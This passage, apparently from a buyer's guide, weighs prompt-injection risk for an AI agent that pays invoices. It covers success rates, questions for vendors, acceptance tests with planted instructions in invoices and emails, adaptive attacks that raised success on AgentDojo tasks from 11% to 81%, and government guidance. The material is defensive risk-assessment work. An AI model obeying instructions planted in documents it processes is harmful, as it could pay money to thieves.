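The restriction also reduces the average loss more than the better model does. Once the restriction is in place, halving the success rate saves only $5,450 a year, so the company shouldn't pay much more than that for the better model.

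In the fifth step, a company can bear the risk itself if it can absorb a $200,000 loss. Otherwise, it should lower the cap or insure the loss.

### When would a better model change the decision?

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the agent's authority to pay in place.

| Change to the case | Current model: large loss once in | Better model: large loss once in | Does the better model change the decision? |
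|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 400 years | No, both fail |
| Limit of once in 300 years | 200 years | 400 years | Yes |
| 0.3% of successes cost $20 million | 667 years | 1,333 years | Yes |
| 0.1% of successes cost $20 million | 2,000 years | 4,000 years | No, both pass |
| 150 attempts a year | 667 years | 1,333 years | Yes |
| 5,000 attempts a year | 20 years | 40 years | No, both fail |

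Halving the success rate changes the decision only if the large loss happens more often than the limit allows, but no more than twice as often. If the company's estimate of the number of attempts alone could be three times too high or too low, the company can't tell whether its risk falls in that narrow range.

A model with a fifth of the current success rate would meet the limit exactly, and one with a tenth would reduce the large loss to once in 2,000 years. Some models do differ that much. Gemini 3.7 Flash had about nine times Fable 5.1's success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. But the company would need the ratio to hold for the attackers who go after $20 million, who are probably the most skilled. A model that halved the overall rate mainly by stopping clumsy attacks would barely change how often the large loss happens.

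The better model can also matter after the company has removed the agent's authority to make payments. Suppose the agent saves $80,000 a year in staff time and suffers five successful injections a year with the current model. The average annual loss is $109,000 with the current model and $54,500 with the rival, so the agent is worth deploying only with the rival. The company can safely base this decision on the success rate because a mistake in the estimate can't ruin the company.

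### Questions for the vendor

| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did the attacker get at each scenario? | A rate for one attempt is useful only if the company will block attackers quickly. Otherwise, ask for the rate at 10, 100 and more. |
| Did the attacker adapt to this product, and which model wrote the attacks? | A static test can rule a product out but is weak evidence in its favour. If stronger attackers are now available, assume that the rate has risen. |
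| Which surface did you test? | If it isn't the one the agent will use, the buyer has no rate for its own case and has to run a test or rely on restrictions. |
| Did you test the product as shipped? | If the rate depends on an optional safeguard, switch it on or use the rate without it. If another model can answer some requests, ask for that model's rate too. |
| What are the raw counts, and which scenarios failed? | The counts give an upper bound on the rate. A failure in a payment scenario matters far more to this buyer than one in a calendar. |
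| Will you retest after every update and warn us beforehand? | If not, the rate expires with the version, and the buyer has to fix the version or repeat its own test. |

VentureBeat suggests that buyers ask vendors what would invalidate their safety case. Anthropic has published such conditions for a different danger, sabotage by its own models. For prompt injection, a vendor might promise to notify customers if any tester breaks more than 5% of scenarios within 100 attempts. A buyer can put such a promise in the contract.

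How much the vendor's answers matter depends on the third step. The company in the invented case could buy from a vendor that answers only half of these questions, because one hijacking would cost at most $200,000 whatever the answers were. If the company still let the agent make payments, it would need good answers to all of the questions and should not deploy the agent without them.

### Testing the buyer's own deployment

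Even a vendor's full answers cover only the vendor's own scenarios. Attacks written for the system being tested can succeed far more often than existing ones. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging software. The target was a Claude model from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but a buyer's testers can copy the method.

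An acceptance test should use a copy of the real deployment, with the same permissions, safeguards and instructions but dummy bank accounts. It has four parts:

1. **Restrictions.** An engineer assumes that the model is already under an attacker's control, takes over the agent's access and tries to cause each outcome on the list. One success means the deployment fails.
2. **The model.** Outside testers plant instructions with harmless goals in invoices and emails, revise them after each failure, and record attempts and successes for each scenario.
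3. **Detection.** Without warning the staff, testers stage a successful hijacking and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop the agent. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.
4. **Ordinary work.** Staff measure how many genuine invoices the agent handles correctly under the restrictions. If it handles too few, somebody will eventually loosen them.

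The first part is the most valuable, and it needs no statistics because the payment software handles the same request the same way every time. The engineer can still miss a route, so a second person should check the list of permissions.

The second part can't justify a deployment that depends on a low success rate. If the agent can make payments, the invented company needs at most 0.1 successful injections a year from 500 attempts to meet its limit, a rate of 0.02%. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 15,000 independent attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. The Australian agency and its partners write that weaknesses in current methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

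After the test, they recommend a phased deployment in which the agent gains access and autonomy gradually. VentureBeat suggests checking a vendor's claims against independent test results for 30 days before expanding the deployment. A month is long enough to find broken workflows and missing logs, but too short to learn much about attacks. If 0.5 injections succeeded a year on average, 96% of 30-day pilots would have none.

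### What should reopen the decision?

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its filters or the model that answers when a filter blocks a request | The success rate and ordinary work |
| The agent gets a new tool, permission or source of outside text | Everything, starting with the list of outcomes |
| Other software begins to act on the agent's output | The list of permissions |
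| Somebody publishes a stronger attacker or a new attack on the product | The success rate, and any permission that depended on it |
| An attack on the company succeeds or nearly does | The restrictions, before the agent restarts |
| Payments grow, or the company's reserves shrink | The limit and the cap |
| The insurer changes its wording | Which losses the company now bears |

In the Australian agency's procurement case, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and the attacker later used permissions that nobody had rechecked. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every quarter, would catch unannounced changes.

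*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. The guidance is mainly for AI developers, and for incidents in which no attacker directs the agent. It makes at least as much sense after an injection, because the attacker may try again.

If approval rests on a success rate, the buyer would have to repeat the whole exercise four or five times a year at OpenAI's recent pace of releases. This is less of a burden for the invented company once its agent can't make payments, because each hijacking would cost at most $200,000 even if an update made the model ten times as easy to hijack. The average loss would still rise from $10,900 to $109,000, which might make the agent a poor investment.

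### What governments tell buyers

Official guidance is clearer about what an agent should be allowed to do than about what attack success rate is acceptable. The Australian agency and its partners give no such rate. Their low-risk rule excludes the invented agent as long as it can make payments. Without that authority, the agent comes much closer to qualifying, though it still reads suppliers' bank details. They also want the organisation, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, because an attacker who controls the agent could have it decide that none do. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* gives Australian government bodies similar advice, listing human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

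In the United States, much of the relevant work is unfinished:

- CAISI asked for evidence on securing agents in January 2026, and the responses may inform later guidelines, according to the Federal Register (2026).
- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In October both were still proposals.
- In August NIST published a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of AI systems, including agents, as described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
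- NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them in November. It is open for comment until 18 December.

Since an executive order of 29 September, US agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A buyer looking for newer guidance should search for both the old and new terms.

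Guidance on interpreting results is harder to find. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover adversarial testing, agent tests or how to interpret results.

Financial firms have little guidance specific to them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, has published a paper on agents. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the paper advises businesses to scrutinise the data and systems they open to agents and to watch for malicious activity. This advice supports the second step but doesn't help buyers read a success rate.

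### Refusing has costs too

A company that decides not to deploy an agent loses whatever the agent would have saved. Many organisations cite weak security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agents, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*. The think tank favours faster adoption, but its complaint is reasonable. A risk owner who is blamed for losses but never for missed savings will reject agents too often.

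A buyer can fix this by counting the savings in the same calculation as the losses. Suppose the hypothetical agent saves $300,000 a year in staff time if it can make payments itself, and $220,000 if people have to check its proposals. Subtracting average losses with the current model leaves about $190,000 a year if it can pay and $209,000 if it can't. The restricted agent is the better choice even for a company that cares only about averages, and refusing to deploy it would cost $209,000 a year.

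The restriction can cost more than it saves. If full authority saved $400,000, the agent would be worth $290,000 a year, and staying within its limit would cost the company $81,000 a year. The risk owner should know that cost. A company that could easily survive a $20 million loss might decide that its limit is too strict. If so, it should change the limit openly before approving the agent.

Refusing to deploy the agent also sends the work back to clerks, whom fraudsters can trick too. The approved list and the cap belong in the payment system, where they limit both clerks and agents.

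A buyer who decides against an agent can still automate the work. Ordinary software can match many invoices to orders without a language model, for example. The NCSC asks organisations to consider whether a lower-risk solution would do, and the Australian agency suggests cutting out low-value processes altogether.

### Do buyers have the data?

The 0.5 successful injections and the 1% share of large losses are made up, and a real buyer would struggle to find better estimates because OWASP counts few incidents, vendors test their own scenarios, and almost nobody knows how often a hijacked agent leads to a very large loss.

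The objection rules out any approval that depends on those numbers. Suppose the company is sure only that there will be between 0.05 and 5 successful injections a year, and that between 0.1% and 10% of them would cost $20 million. The large loss could then happen anywhere from once in 20,000 years to once every two years. The limit of once in 1,000 years is well inside that range, so the company can't tell whether the unrestricted agent meets it.

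The objection matters much less for the restricted agent. Over the same range, its average loss runs from about $1,000 to $190,000 a year. Even the highest figure is below the $220,000 the agent saves, so the company can deploy it without knowing which figure is right. If the agent saved only $100,000, the company would need better data. It could get some by starting with a cap of a few thousand dollars and logging every attempted injection.

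A buyer can also start from the limit and work out how often attacks could succeed without exceeding it. If the agent can make payments and 1% of successful attacks cause large losses, the company would have to believe that attackers will succeed less than once in ten years. It may not know the true rate, but it can ask whether anyone involved in the decision would sign a statement saying so.

A company needs almost none of this data for the first three steps. Even without knowing how often attackers will try, it can see that an agent able to pay $20 million to anyone could pay it to a thief.
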